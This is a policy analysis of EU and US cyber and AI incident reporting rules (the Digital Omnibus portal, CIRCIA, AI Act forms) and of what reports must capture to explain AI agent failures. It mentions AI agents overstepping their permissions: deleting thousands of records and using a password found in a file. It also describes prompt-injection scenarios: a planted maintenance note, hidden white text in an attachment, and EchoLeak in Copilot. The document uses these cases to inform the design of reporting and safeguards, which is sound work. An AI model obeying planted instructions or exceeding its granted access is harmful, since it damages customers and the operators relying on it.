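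To file a report, an employee signs in to a personal EU account with two-factor authentication and selects the CSIRT of the right country, usually the one where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. If she picks the wrong one, the report may be invalid, and she would have to submit it again. Her authorised colleagues can see the report and continue it if she is unavailable when more facts arrive. The CSIRT also checks that she represents the manufacturer, but she can file up to 20 reports before that check becomes compulsory.

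The CSIRT that receives the report forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, and shares some of the information with market surveillance authorities. In exceptional cases it may hold the report back for security reasons. If the manufacturer claims such an exception in its 72-hour report, ENISA at first receives only part of the content.

It is too early to tell whether the platform has improved reporting. The FAQ, which ENISA updated on 15 October, gives no number of reports, and the agency's first report on trends is not due until September 2028. According to the FAQ, companies cannot yet connect their own systems to the platform and have to fill in the forms by hand. The platform will accept voluntary reports, including near misses, only in a later phase.

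The platform is also a limited test of the larger plan, because it serves one law and sends every report first to one kind of authority. The single-entry point would have to route reports to the right supervisor, data protection authority or CSIRT under five laws. Companies can already pick the wrong recipient under one law, and they would have more chances to do so with five unless the portal selects the recipients automatically.

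### Objections to the portal, and the replies

Critics worry first that the EU portal would weaken contact between companies and the authorities that help them. Under NIS2, a CSIRT should respond within 24 hours of an early warning where possible, and give practical advice if the company asks for it. CENTR argues that national portals would let operators of essential services keep their established channels to the authorities. The Commission replied in its February slides that the EU portal is only a tool for meeting legal duties, that direct channels would remain, and that existing national platforms could connect to it. This is a fair answer, because NIS2 would still oblige the CSIRT to respond and nothing in Article 23a stops a company from contacting the authorities directly.

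The security objection is harder to dismiss. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden warn that the portal would gather information about the vulnerabilities of public and private bodies in one place, and that a breakdown could have considerable consequences. CENTR adds that simple configuration errors, as well as attacks, could do damage. It points to the internet's domain name system, whose designers divided responsibility among many operators so that no single failure would bring it down.

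ENISA presented possible solutions at a February 2026 workshop with more than 150 participants from member states. One option was not to store reports centrally, which in the Commission's view removes the single point of failure. This would leave less data for attackers to steal, but companies would still need another way to report if the portal broke down during a large attack.

Without central storage, anyone who wanted to compare AI-related failures across the EU would have to obtain the reports from the authorities of 27 countries. The design that best answers the security objection is therefore among the worst for learning from failures, and neither side has published much about this drawback.

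Another objection is that few companies need an EU portal. CENTR points out that most companies based in the EU answer to the authorities of one country, so the portal would mainly benefit firms from outside the EU and some telecoms providers. This is true of the bank in the example. Its supervisor and data protection authority may well be in the same city, and a national portal could serve both.

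The argument applies less well to AI failures. Thousands of companies in different countries may use the same model, and a fault in it could cause a leak in Portugal and a service failure in Finland. With national portals, regulators would see the connection only if countries shared the reports they received. The Presidency's June draft asked countries only to "endeavour" to make their portals work together, and left each in control of what it shares.

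National portals could also cost more in total. In its slides, the Commission estimates that a national platform would cost €150,000 to €1.5 million and need two to four staff to maintain it, with more for complex designs. Across 27 countries, that is about €4 million to €40 million and 54 to 108 staff, compared with €6 million and eight staff for the EU portal. The Commission is hardly neutral here, and some countries have already paid for their own platforms. On the other hand, its national figures assume a platform that covers only two or three laws.

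The last complaint, that a portal with unchanged definitions only moves the burden, is stronger than the others. The Commission told governments that the portal would not substantively change the existing requirements. The bank would fill in fewer forms, but it would still need expensive lawyers to decide whether the incident was "major" under DORA and whether it created a "high risk" under GDPR. The six governments call harmonisation a prerequisite for simplification, and DIGITALEUROPE, which supports the portal, says that simplification cannot stop with it.

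The Commission is responding by standardising the forms. Digital Watch's *EU adopts unified cyber incident reporting templates under NIS2* describes how a group of member states, the Commission and ENISA adopted common templates for NIS2 reports in May 2026. The Commission plans to adopt them formally. The omnibus would add a common template for data breaches and allow one for the CER Directive. Common templates will help a company that reports under NIS2 in several countries more than they help the bank, which must report different information about the same weekend under two laws.

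### Timetable and negotiations

Under the Commission's proposal, companies would have to use the portal starting 18 months after the law enters into force. ENISA would first test it separately for each law, and the Commission would then have to confirm that it works reliably and keeps reports confidential. Failing that assessment could delay the start by up to six months.

The Council has moved away from this plan. Pisonero Hernández's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reported that by June 2026 more than a dozen governments backed a compromise with flexible national entry points. Estonia suggested a common open-source solution, and the Presidency's draft tasked ENISA with developing one for countries that want it. The Cypriot Presidency hoped to settle the mandate by the end of June, but governments agreed on it only in October, under the Irish Presidency.

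The mandate calls for a national entry point in each country and an EU information point, which is close to what the six governments had asked for. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the mandate also contains provisions on cross-border notifications and towards a harmonised framework.

Parliament may take the other side. In July, CENTR found it inclined to keep the EU portal. Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees had published a joint draft report in June that includes cybersecurity measures, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) cites the German news site netzpolitik.org and expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, which it must do before it can negotiate with the Council.

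If Parliament and the Council agreed quickly and the law entered into force in October 2027, the Commission's portal would become compulsory in April 2029, or in October 2029 if the tests went badly. By then, companies would have been reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems for more than a year through whatever separate channels the AI authorities had set up.

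## How the US rules let one report serve several agencies

Unlike the EU portal, CIRCIA leaves the existing reporting channels in place and adds another, to CISA. A company that already has to give another federal agency much the same report can skip the one to CISA if that agency shares its copy with CISA. Congress passed the law in 2022, but the reporting duties depend on a final rule that CISA has not yet issued. Most of the known detail comes from the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, and some of it may change.

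### What companies would have to report

The US government treats 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including energy, finance, health care and information technology. CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) would cover every organisation in these sectors that is too big to count as a small business. They would also cover smaller organisations that meet a test for their sector, such as hospitals with at least 100 beds and water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. The Congressional Research Service puts the total at about 316,000 organisations.

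The proposal has no category for AI developers. Large developers would probably be covered anyway, because they belong to the information technology sector and are not small businesses. A small software firm would be covered if, for instance, its product has privileged access to computing resources, as many AI agents do.

The law itself, in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), provides for three kinds of report:

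- An organisation reports a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. CISA may not set a shorter deadline.
- It reports a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying, even if the attack was too minor to count as a covered incident.
- It sends a supplemental report promptly when it learns something substantially new or pays a ransom later on. This duty lasts until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved.

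The organisation must also preserve data relevant to the incident. For an AI failure, that ought to include the agent's logs and the version of the model that was running, though the law leaves the specifics to the final rule.

### An agency that reads what it receives

CISA must by law analyse the reports it receives, whereas ENISA would run the EU portal but could not open most of the reports that pass through it. CISA must also make each report available within 24 hours to the agencies responsible for the sector and to other federal agencies that the President or a delegate selects. Every three months it must publish anonymised findings and recommendations. For the most serious incidents, it must also review the details and tell others how to prevent a repeat.

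These duties provide for both aggregate and causal analysis, which Article 23a of the EU proposal does not. But they focus on attackers, requiring CISA to study how adversaries got past security controls and which controls worked. An analyst following those instructions would learn how someone tricked an AI agent, but would have little reason to ask why the agent had permission to do so much damage.

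### One outage at an electricity company

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to plan repairs and to switch parts of its network on and off. An attacker hides instructions in a contractor's maintenance note. At six on Tuesday morning the agent reads the note, treats the instructions as a genuine request and cuts power to 80,000 homes. Engineers restore it by nine. By noon they have found the note and believe someone planted it.

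The company's CIRCIA report is due by noon on Friday. The company must also file Form OE-417, which covers electrical emergencies and disturbances, with the Department of Energy. If the attack affected systems that control the high-voltage grid, a reliability standard called CIP-008-6 may require a report to the electricity industry's information-sharing centre and to CISA. If the company is listed on the stock market, it may also have to inform investors. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with utilities, describes how these duties overlap.

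The company can skip the CIRCIA report only if its report to the Department of Energy meets every condition of the exception for "substantially similar" reports.

The first condition is that a law, regulation or contract requires the company to report to another federal agency. OE-417 meets this condition. The CIP-008-6 report does not clearly meet it, because it goes to the industry centre, which is not a federal agency, and to CISA, which is not "another" agency. A voluntary call to the FBI would not count.

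The report must also contain substantially similar information, a requirement OE-417 would probably not meet. CISA's proposed report covers the design of the company's systems, its security controls and any unfixed weaknesses. OE-417 is also used to report storms and broken transformers, where these details matter less. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers and industry complained that CISA had set the standard so high that few existing reports, if any, would meet it.

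Timing is easier. One industry panelist said their sector already had to report within an hour, according to *Cybersecurity Regulations*, a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A deadline that short leaves plenty of time to forward the report to CISA. But a company can say little about causes after an hour, so the updates matter more than the first report. The exception covers updates only if the other agency requires them on similar terms. Otherwise the company must send its updates directly to CISA.

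Finally, CISA and the Department of Energy need a formal agreement and a working way to share reports. Until they have both, the company must file twice, however similar the two reports are. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) notes that CISA's proposal did not name any existing reporting requirement that would qualify for the exception.

If the exception does not apply, CISA gets its own report, with details of the planted note and the weakness it exploited, and passes it to the Department of Energy within a day. If the exception does apply, CISA gets a copy of the energy report and has to rely on the questions the department asked, although it may still contact the company. A strict standard of similarity therefore saves companies little work. A looser one would save them more, but CISA would more often receive a report that leaves out how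 the attack worked.

The EU AI Act's rule on overlapping reports removes most of the AI Act report without ensuring that the remaining report covers the AI system. CIRCIA lets one report replace another only if their content is similar. But neither law requires questions about the model, so an agency could satisfy CIRCIA's test with a thorough cybersecurity report that never mentions what the AI agent was allowed to do.

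Electricity companies may submit their CIP-008-6 reports on the OE-417 form, so one form can serve two regimes. Sharing a form is much easier here than it would be for a bank, a port and a hospital, because both regimes cover the same companies and the same grid.

### Which AI failures count as cyber incidents

Now suppose there was no attacker, and the agent cut off the same 80,000 homes because of a faulty update. The Department of Energy would still receive a form about the outage, but CISA would probably receive nothing.

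The reason is a phrase in the definition. The proposed rule defines a cyber incident as an event that actually jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority". An organisation must report such an incident if it leads to at least one of these effects:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
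- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised cloud provider, another hosting or service provider, or the supply chain.

The proposal adds that the first three effects count "regardless of cause", but this applies only to events that are already cyber incidents, so it does not bring in every serious software failure. On the most natural reading, harm from an update that the company installed itself does not occur without lawful authority, even if the update causes a citywide blackout.

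| AI failure at a covered organisation | Report to CISA under the proposed rule? |
|---|---|
| An attacker manipulates the organisation's AI agent and stops a service | Yes |
| A thief copies the weights of its AI model | Probably, as a substantial loss of confidentiality |
| Another company's AI agent breaks into its network | Yes, if the effects are serious enough |
| Its own agent gets into systems that it had no permission to use | Unclear |
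| Its own agent deletes important records that it had permission to delete | Probably not |
| A model makes wrong forecasts after a faulty update | No |
| A lending model discriminates against some applicants | No |
| Staff stop a manipulated agent before it does anything | No, if it never actually endangered a system |

CIRCIA would therefore probably cover the theft of a frontier model's weights even if nobody is hurt, a case that California's SB 53 misses.

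The rule is less helpful when the intruder is an AI agent. The organisation that experiences the incident must report it, but may not know that the intruder was an AI system. The agent's developer could have the agent's instructions, logs and perhaps a record of its reasoning, but would have no duty to report under CIRCIA unless the incident also endangered the developer's own systems.

When an agent exceeds its permissions and no attacker is involved, whether the company must report it depends on what "lawful authority" means for software. A company that gives an agent a password has arguably authorised whatever the agent does with it. If the agent finds a second password in an old file and uses that, the company hasn't authorised the use, but it hasn't suffered a break-in in the usual sense either. Lawyers for two companies with identical failures could reasonably disagree about whether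 to report, and if only one company did, an analyst counting the reports would see one failure instead of two.

The definition also affects what companies find out for themselves. The 72-hour reporting period starts when an organisation reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred. If the electricity company's engineers assume that the agent malfunctioned and restart it without investigating, they may never find the planted note, and the reporting period will not start.

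Unlike the EU's NIS2, CIRCIA also leaves out most near misses, because Congress excluded events that "imminently, but not actually" endanger a system.

### The 2023 plan for common terms

Because Congress knew that CIRCIA would overlap with older rules, the law created a Cyber Incident Reporting Council of federal agencies to coordinate the rules. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, published a study informed by the council's work. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2023) note in *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* that 33 departments and agencies contributed.

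The study examined 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents. Of these, 45 were in force at 22 agencies and seven were not yet in force, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023). Agencies disagreed about what counted as an incident, when the reporting deadline began to run, what the report should contain and how to submit it. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, lists two further obstacles from the study: agencies lacked resources, and some lacked the legal power to change their rules.

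DHS made eight recommendations. The central one was that agencies adopt a model definition of a reportable incident wherever practicable. The definition covers incidents that lead to a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously disrupt the organisation's work, or expose many people's personal information. It also covers incidents still under investigation that could turn out to have such effects. The study also included a model form, which agencies could adopt whole or use for common questions in their own forms.

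The model definition would make reports easier to compare, but it would not cover many more AI failures. A discriminatory lending model, for example, does not expose anyone's data or stop the bank from working. The study dealt with differences between cybersecurity regimes, so AI failures that none of them covers would still be left out.

### What has happened since

The Congressional Research Service compares the differing incident reporting rules that three agencies inside DHS have since written or proposed. The Coast Guard's rule, in force since July 2025, requires ships and ports to report "without delay" to the National Response Center, a federal emergency line. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has proposed that pipeline, rail and bus operators report to CISA within 24 hours, while CIRCIA allows 72. The Coast Guard declined to adopt CISA's proposed definition, saying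 that the two reports serve different operational purposes.

A pipeline facility at a port could fall under all three rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that nobody has established how many such facilities there are. TSA's proposal covers only about 293 operators, so the overlap within DHS could be a serious nuisance for a few companies while affecting almost no others.

GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026), which has the same main title as the March report, found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Of these, 48 required companies to report incidents, including 15 in financial services. The difference between this count and the 45 reporting requirements counted in 2023 doesn't show an increase, because GAO used its own search terms and categories and warns that others might not reproduce its results exactly. GAO also calls the requirements only "potentially"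 duplicative, since few companies are subject to all of those in their sector.

GAO found little sign that the government had acted on the 2023 study. As of May 2026, DHS had not reported what it had done about the recommendations. A forum where regulators had informally discussed harmonisation had not been active since late 2024. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which leads the work, did not answer GAO's questions.

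GAO has also held panels with industry representatives. At one in 2025, a participant said the country was no closer to a solution than ten years earlier. At the September 2025 panel, one or two of the seven members described differences in the detail, deadlines and thresholds that agencies set for reports, and several said the paperwork took time away from dealing with incidents. Six representatives of the energy, finance and health sectors made much the same complaints at a meeting in July 2026. Geller (2026), in *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, reports that they named rules they said made their jobs much harder.

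These panels are good evidence of where the rules clash. In one example from the July panel, a credit union may have to report a single incident to its regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours and under stock market rules within four business days. The panels don't reliably show how much the clashes cost because, as Ampyx Cyber points out, GAO chose the July participants from organisations that had already commented on CIRCIA or harmonisation, and "a few" participants in GAO's summary means one or two.

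### The dispute over the threshold

CISA held four online town halls on its proposal in June 2026. Several speakers argued that the definition of a covered incident was too broad and that the agency would receive too many reports of little value. The proposal applies to everything a covered organisation runs, so a water company would have to report a serious attack on its payroll system even if the attack didn't affect the water supply. Many speakers also wanted CISA to drop the size test, which covers large companies regardless of what they do within their sector.

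CISA's officials kept asking speakers at the meetings for specific wording and objective criteria, according to Fein and colleagues. The officials did not promise to narrow the definition and said little publicly to defend it.

The best reason to keep the reporting threshold low is that a high one can hide patterns. Suppose forty mid-sized companies use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker tampers with one of its add-ons so that it leaks a few passwords from each company. None suffers a serious disruption, so if companies reported only major incidents, CISA would receive no reports. With reports from all forty, it would identify the add-on within days.

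CISA's proposal would cover this case because the fourth effect in its definition, unauthorised access through a supplier, has no minimum size. Each company would have to report even a small leak. Companies that build on the same few AI models and tools are especially likely to share a weakness, so this part of the definition is the most worth keeping for learning about AI failures.

In the electricity sector, a demanding threshold can lead to very few reports. In the first four years of CIP-008-6, the sector's reliability body counted sixteen reports, and none described an incident serious enough to meet the standard's definition of reportable. Attackers may rarely have got through, or the threshold may have been too high to cover what they did, but sixteen reports are too few to tell which.

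The number of reports is still a reasonable concern, because CISA has been short of resources and unread reports would be no use. CISA could exempt isolated incidents on systems that do not affect critical services, and accept a very short report when a small leak came through a supplier. This would remove many of the less useful reports and keep most of the information about patterns across incidents. Cost is a weaker objection. The Congressional Research Service gives an estimate of $1.4 billion for industry over 11 years, or about $400 a year for each covered organisation, although those that suffer incidents would pay far more than the average.

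Like critics of the EU portal, speakers also worried about the security of keeping so many detailed reports in one place. Stolen reports would make companies' weaknesses much easier to find, although the Congressional Research Service points out that those weaknesses exist whether or not companies report them. CISA said it was willing to hear how it could ask for less information. Asking for less would make the reports safer to hold but less useful for working out why an attack succeeded.

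### Where the rule stands

DHS met all 13 CIRCIA requirements due by March 2024, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. DHS then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. CISA cancelled town halls planned for March and April 2026 because its funding had lapsed, and held them in June instead.

CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and Mascellino found it still listed as pending on 10 November. The government does not appear to have published it since. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December, and a new rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Until the rule takes effect, most companies that report to CISA do so voluntarily. CISA hasn't announced whether companies will file their CIRCIA reports on the reporting form it revised in November.

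The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the text under review is not public, so it is unclear how far CISA has changed its proposal. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, Federal News Network reported. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House also aims to bring CIRCIA closer to what industry wants. Both suggest a narrower rule or a broader exception. Fein and colleagues are more doubtful, because CISA did not commit at the town halls to revisiting what counts as "substantially similar".

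Even a broad exception would take time to help companies, because CISA must negotiate a separate agreement with each agency. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave the burden on companies largely unchanged for years. It suggests that Congress could define "substantially similar" in the law itself. Congress could use the same amendment to require a few questions about any AI system involved, so that a single report would still include that information.

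## What the forms ask and what AI failure analysis needs

Extra questions about AI improve a shared report only if the answers help someone explain the failure. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start with the possible causes of an agent's failure and work out what evidence would reveal them. They borrow the approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the airline's management decisions, through supervision and working conditions, to the pilot's mistake.

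Some causes, called system factors, lie in how developers built the agent. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (instructions that the developer supplies with every use) and the scaffolding (ordinary code that connects the model to its users and tools). A system factor can affect every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter people excessively. OpenAI suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had caused the problem in combination. OpenAI had full access to the model and could still offer only a hypothesis, so a customer filling in a form within three days will rarely be able to offer more.

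Contextual factors are the task, tools and information an agent works with. Suppose a support agent normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice, but the order system limits lookups on busy days. The agent then gives generic advice, although the agent itself has not changed. An agent may also have more tools than its task requires, or read a web page in which someone has planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

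Cognitive errors are flaws in how an agent handles its task and information. Ezell and colleagues sort them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. A coding agent that adds payments to a website might overlook code that already does part of the job, or fail to grasp that a subscription means charging the customer every month. It might decide to build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available, or write the right code but leave out error handling. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that agents think like people.

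One failure often involves all three. When a planted instruction makes an agent leak data, the developer could filter the agent's inputs better, and the company using the agent could block websites known to carry such instructions. A report that names a single cause may reach only one of the parties that could prevent a repeat.

### The evidence each cause requires

Documents about the system, including a record of changes to it, can reveal system factors. Information about the tools can reveal contextual factors, such as a permission the agent did not need. Investigators can find cognitive errors only by reading the activity logs, which record what the agent read, what it wrote while reasoning and what it did, or by running the same agent again under the same conditions. Without logs, they can report that an agent made a bad decision but can hardly explain how. The logs are still imperfect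 evidence, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its answer.

EchoLeak, a weakness in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much a public account can leave out. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's scaffolding had missed both the malicious text and the leak, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Those two errors would probably need different fixes, and investigators could tell which one occurred only from the logs.

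Ezell and colleagues want only some of this evidence in the report. The report would give the exact versions of the model and the system, links to public documentation, and redacted excerpts from the logs. It would also list the agent's tools, what each one allowed the agent to do, and which data each gave it access to. The company would keep the rest and provide it to investigators on request: the complete logs, the record of changes, documents on training and testing, how the agent obtained access to each tool, and the state of the tools before and after the failure.

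This works only if the company still has the evidence. In 2025, Anthropic stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If the bank's fraud agent misdirects a letter in March and the customer complains in May, the log that explains the mistake may have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage when failures are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money.

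The framework is a reasoned proposal, but the paper applies it to just one case, using only public information. This does not show that investigators who follow the framework would agree on causes or find better fixes. The framework is still a sensible standard for judging forms because its requirements are specific enough to check for.

### Five forms compared

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is the draft form that would accompany Article 73. General-purpose models have a separate form, which dates from 4 November 2025 and has fields that follow the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The OECD has proposed 29 criteria for AI incident reports, and CSET has proposed a list of components for mandatory ones. The table relies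 on Sidhu and colleagues' descriptions of both proposals.

The fifth is CISA's cyber form, revised in November 2026. Most of the detail here comes from the *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, a draft that CISA filed for clearance, so the live form may differ in places.

| | High-risk AI systems (Commission draft) | General-purpose models (Commission) | OECD criteria | CSET components | CISA cyber form |
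|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Software and firmware version | The model involved | More emphasis on how the system was used | System cards, model cards and datasheets | Affected systems and their vulnerabilities |
| Logs | No field | Description of material showing the model's involvement | None described | "Technical data" | Traces of the attack; malware files go in separately |
| Autonomy and tools | No field | No separate item | Autonomy; whether several systems interacted | Surrounding context | Attackers' techniques |
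| Cause | Likely cause at first, root causes in the final report | Chain of events, then root-cause analysis | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and overreliance | Detailed categories from the start | Type of incident |
| Safeguards | Only measures taken afterwards | Safeguards that failed or that someone got around | None described | Existing safeguards and policies | A question on general preparedness, proposed in 2025 |
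| Free text | One box for failure, effects and likely cause; others for the provider's analysis | Descriptions of events and causes | Room to expand on categories | None described | Short summary; optional description of techniques |

The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems appears to be adapted from one for physical products. It has fields for a serial number, a batch number and a catalogue number, and at one point it calls the provider the "manufacturer". Those numbers help an authority recall a faulty scanner, but they help much less with an agent whose behaviour depends on its prompt, its permissions and the content it has recently read.

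Even the version field may not identify the model, because a software company could truthfully enter the version of its own product and never name the model inside it. An analyst would have no way to find the other products built on that model. The form also has a field for the number of users affected, but a credit-scoring system harms loan applicants, while its users are the bank's employees. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's criteria cover a wider range of affected people.

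The European Commission says it is seeking alignment with the OECD's reporting framework, but its draft form is not yet aligned because it leaves out the OECD's questions about autonomy and about several AI systems interacting. The form does have a field where the provider lists any other authority that already has a report on the incident and the law that required that report. This would help shared intake a great deal, because an AI authority could use the answer to find the bank's DORA report on the same failure.

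The form for general-purpose models comes closer to what Ezell and colleagues want. Under the Code of Practice, the root-cause analysis covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The final report also covers related patterns the developer has noticed, which can include near misses. But only developers of the most capable models use this form, not the hotel or bank that gave an agent its permissions.

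Of the five forms, CISA's has the best vocabulary for describing attacks. It uses MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that consistent terms make it easier to compare reports and warn other targets. The draft form requires reporters to answer the question about techniques even when an agent went wrong without an attacker, and to say whether the techniques appeared on office, industrial or mobile systems. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes prompt injection, but the draft question offers only ATT&CK.

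Both free text and fixed categories can produce uninformative reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. For example, a provider could fill the Commission's main box with "the system gave wrong results and we have corrected it". Categories are uninformative when they are too broad. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and one because it misread a stop sign. A broad scheme could record both as collisions caused by conditions unlike those in the training data, and an engineer would learn almost nothing about what to repair.

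Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that combines the two. The reporter first describes what the system did, without explaining it, and then ticks suspected factors such as data, model, user behaviour or governance. The form appears to require the model's version but leaves the fields for the agent's autonomy, tools and safeguards optional. Those fields matter most in the following example.

### Two agents that delete customer records

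A hotel group uses an AI agent to handle guests' requests to erase their personal data. Someone sends a request and attaches a letter containing a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to erase the records of everyone who stayed in March. The agent follows the instruction and erases 4,000 records.

A furniture retailer uses an agent to answer questions about deliveries. The team that installed it gave it an administrator's account to save time. An employee asks the agent to tidy up the customer list, meaning to have it correct the spelling of street names. The agent deletes the records of 4,000 customers who have not ordered for a year.

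Both companies switch off the agent the same day and restore the records from backups two days later. Neither agent would be high-risk under the AI Act, but both companies probably have to report a personal data breach under GDPR, which covers destroyed data as well as leaked data. The first six rows of this table are a plausible set of common fields that every regulator using a shared form would receive.

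| Field | Hotel group | Furniture retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI agent deleted customer records | AI agent deleted customer records |
| People affected | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Data | Names, addresses, past bookings | Names, addresses, past orders |
| Harm | Records unavailable for two days | Records unavailable for two days |
| Model | Same model and version | Same model and version |
| Response | Agent off, records restored | Agent off, records restored |
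| **Added:** Who wrote the text that the agent acted on? | An unknown outsider | An employee |
| **Added:** Could it delete records without approval, and did its task require that? | Yes, and yes, for one guest at a time | Yes, but no |
| **Added:** Which safeguard should have stopped it? | A filter for planted instructions, which missed the hidden text | None in place |

An analyst with only the common core would count two identical incidents and might suspect the model, but the fixes have little in common. The retailer can take away the administrator's account without making the agent worse at answering questions about deliveries. The hotel group cannot remove the permission to delete, because deleting records is the agent's job. It has to make sure that a request can erase only the records of the guest who sent it, and that the agent does not follow instructions in attachments.

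The second added field alone would separate these two cases, but the other two are also useful. Suppose a third company's agent also had an administrator's account, and an outsider's hidden text triggered the incident. The company's answer about permissions would match the retailer's, and only its answer about who wrote the text would reveal the attack.

A single field for "the cause" would do worse than these three. It could separate failures that look the same in the common core, but it can also hide what they share. The hotel group would enter an attack and the retailer a configuration error, so an analyst might file the cases in separate categories. Yet both agents could delete thousands of records at once without a person checking, and a limit on bulk deletions would have contained both failures.

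CISA's draft would distinguish the two incidents better than the common core. The hotel group could tick "hacking" or "social engineering", and the retailer could tick "human (or technology) errors", whose examples include a misconfigured system. The option for errors may be missing from the live form, since neither Pogorelec nor Mascellino lists it among the incident types there. The hotel group could also choose correctly only if somebody had opened the letter and found the white text. If its staff assumed that the agent had malfunctioned, they would report an error, as the retailer would.

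### How much detail harmonisation loses

The two identical records are evidence that harmonisation loses detail only if at least one regime's own form had included a question about the missing fact and the company knew the answer in time to report it. If the merger dropped the question, regulators can restore it. If no form ever included it, they need to add a field, and if the company didn't yet know the answer, they need a later report.

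CISA cut back its proposed questions after one commenter objected to the burden, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The earlier proposal included details on every affected system, such as its type, location and services, and on the kinds of users affected. CISA then allowed companies to group similar systems together, and kept full details only for systems that had contributed to the damage. It also decided to ask most reporters for the number of affected users instead of the type, keeping the longer question for federal agencies and for companies whose regulators require it.

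That loses some detail, but the loss is modest and sensible. To explain an attack, an analyst needs a description of the server that let the attacker in far more than a description of 300 identical laptops. The pressure to cut detail came from the length of the form, and it would have existed even if the form had served a single regime. Sharing a form increases the pressure because each additional regime adds questions that most reporters find irrelevant.

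Merging these forms would lose few AI-specific details, because the forms mostly don't collect them. The Commission wrote its draft form for high-risk systems to serve only one law, yet it has no field for logs, autonomy, tools or existing safeguards. Reporting under GDPR and DORA doesn't cover an agent's permissions either. A merger therefore wouldn't make the hotel's white text any harder to find.

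Missing facts at the deadline are a separate problem. The hotel group has 72 hours under the current GDPR rules, but it may take a week to work out what the agent read. A more detailed form would not help by then. It could do harm, because staff who must select a cause will select the most likely one, and that early guess can stay in the record. Sidhu and colleagues suggest letting reporters mark an answer as known, estimated or unknown. This would be easy to add and would let an analyst exclude the guesses.

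Harmonisation can also add information by forcing regimes to agree on what a field means. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's draft does not define the end date of an incident. The hotel's incident might end on Monday, when staff switch off the agent, or on Wednesday, when the records return. Two forms with an "end date" field could therefore collect dates that are not comparable. A harmonised template would fix this if it defined the field, but sharing only the label would make the data look more comparable than they are.

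This evidence suggests that critics of shared forms are right about a risk but overstate how much the forms are to blame for what is missing now. The evidence comes only from the forms themselves, because nobody can yet compare completed AI reports from before and after a merger.

### A common core with staged reports and annexes

The usual remedy is to keep the shared part of the form short and add technical questions only where they apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2024) recommends a limited set of questions for everyone, further questions for each kind of incident, and additional technical fields for organisations that can fill them in.

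CISA's reporting portal already asks a minimum set of questions and adds others for particular regimes, according to its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*. Earlier answers determine which questions appear, so no reporter sees them all. The reporter names the law that requires the report, and CISA intends to forward the report to the relevant regulator if it has an agreement with that regulator. Reporters submit files containing malicious code through a separate form, and the incident number links the files to the report. CISA has not built this system for AI failures, and it plans to use a different set of questions for CIRCIA.

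Finance has working models of the shared vocabulary and the staged report. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE defines the items for reports on cyberattacks and other operational failures, and has a machine-readable version. Authorities decide how much of it to adopt. Some items are optional, and a firm can complete more of them at each stage, from initial to intermediate to final report. A bank that reports to supervisors in three countries could use the same definitions in all three, even if one supervisor wants more detail.

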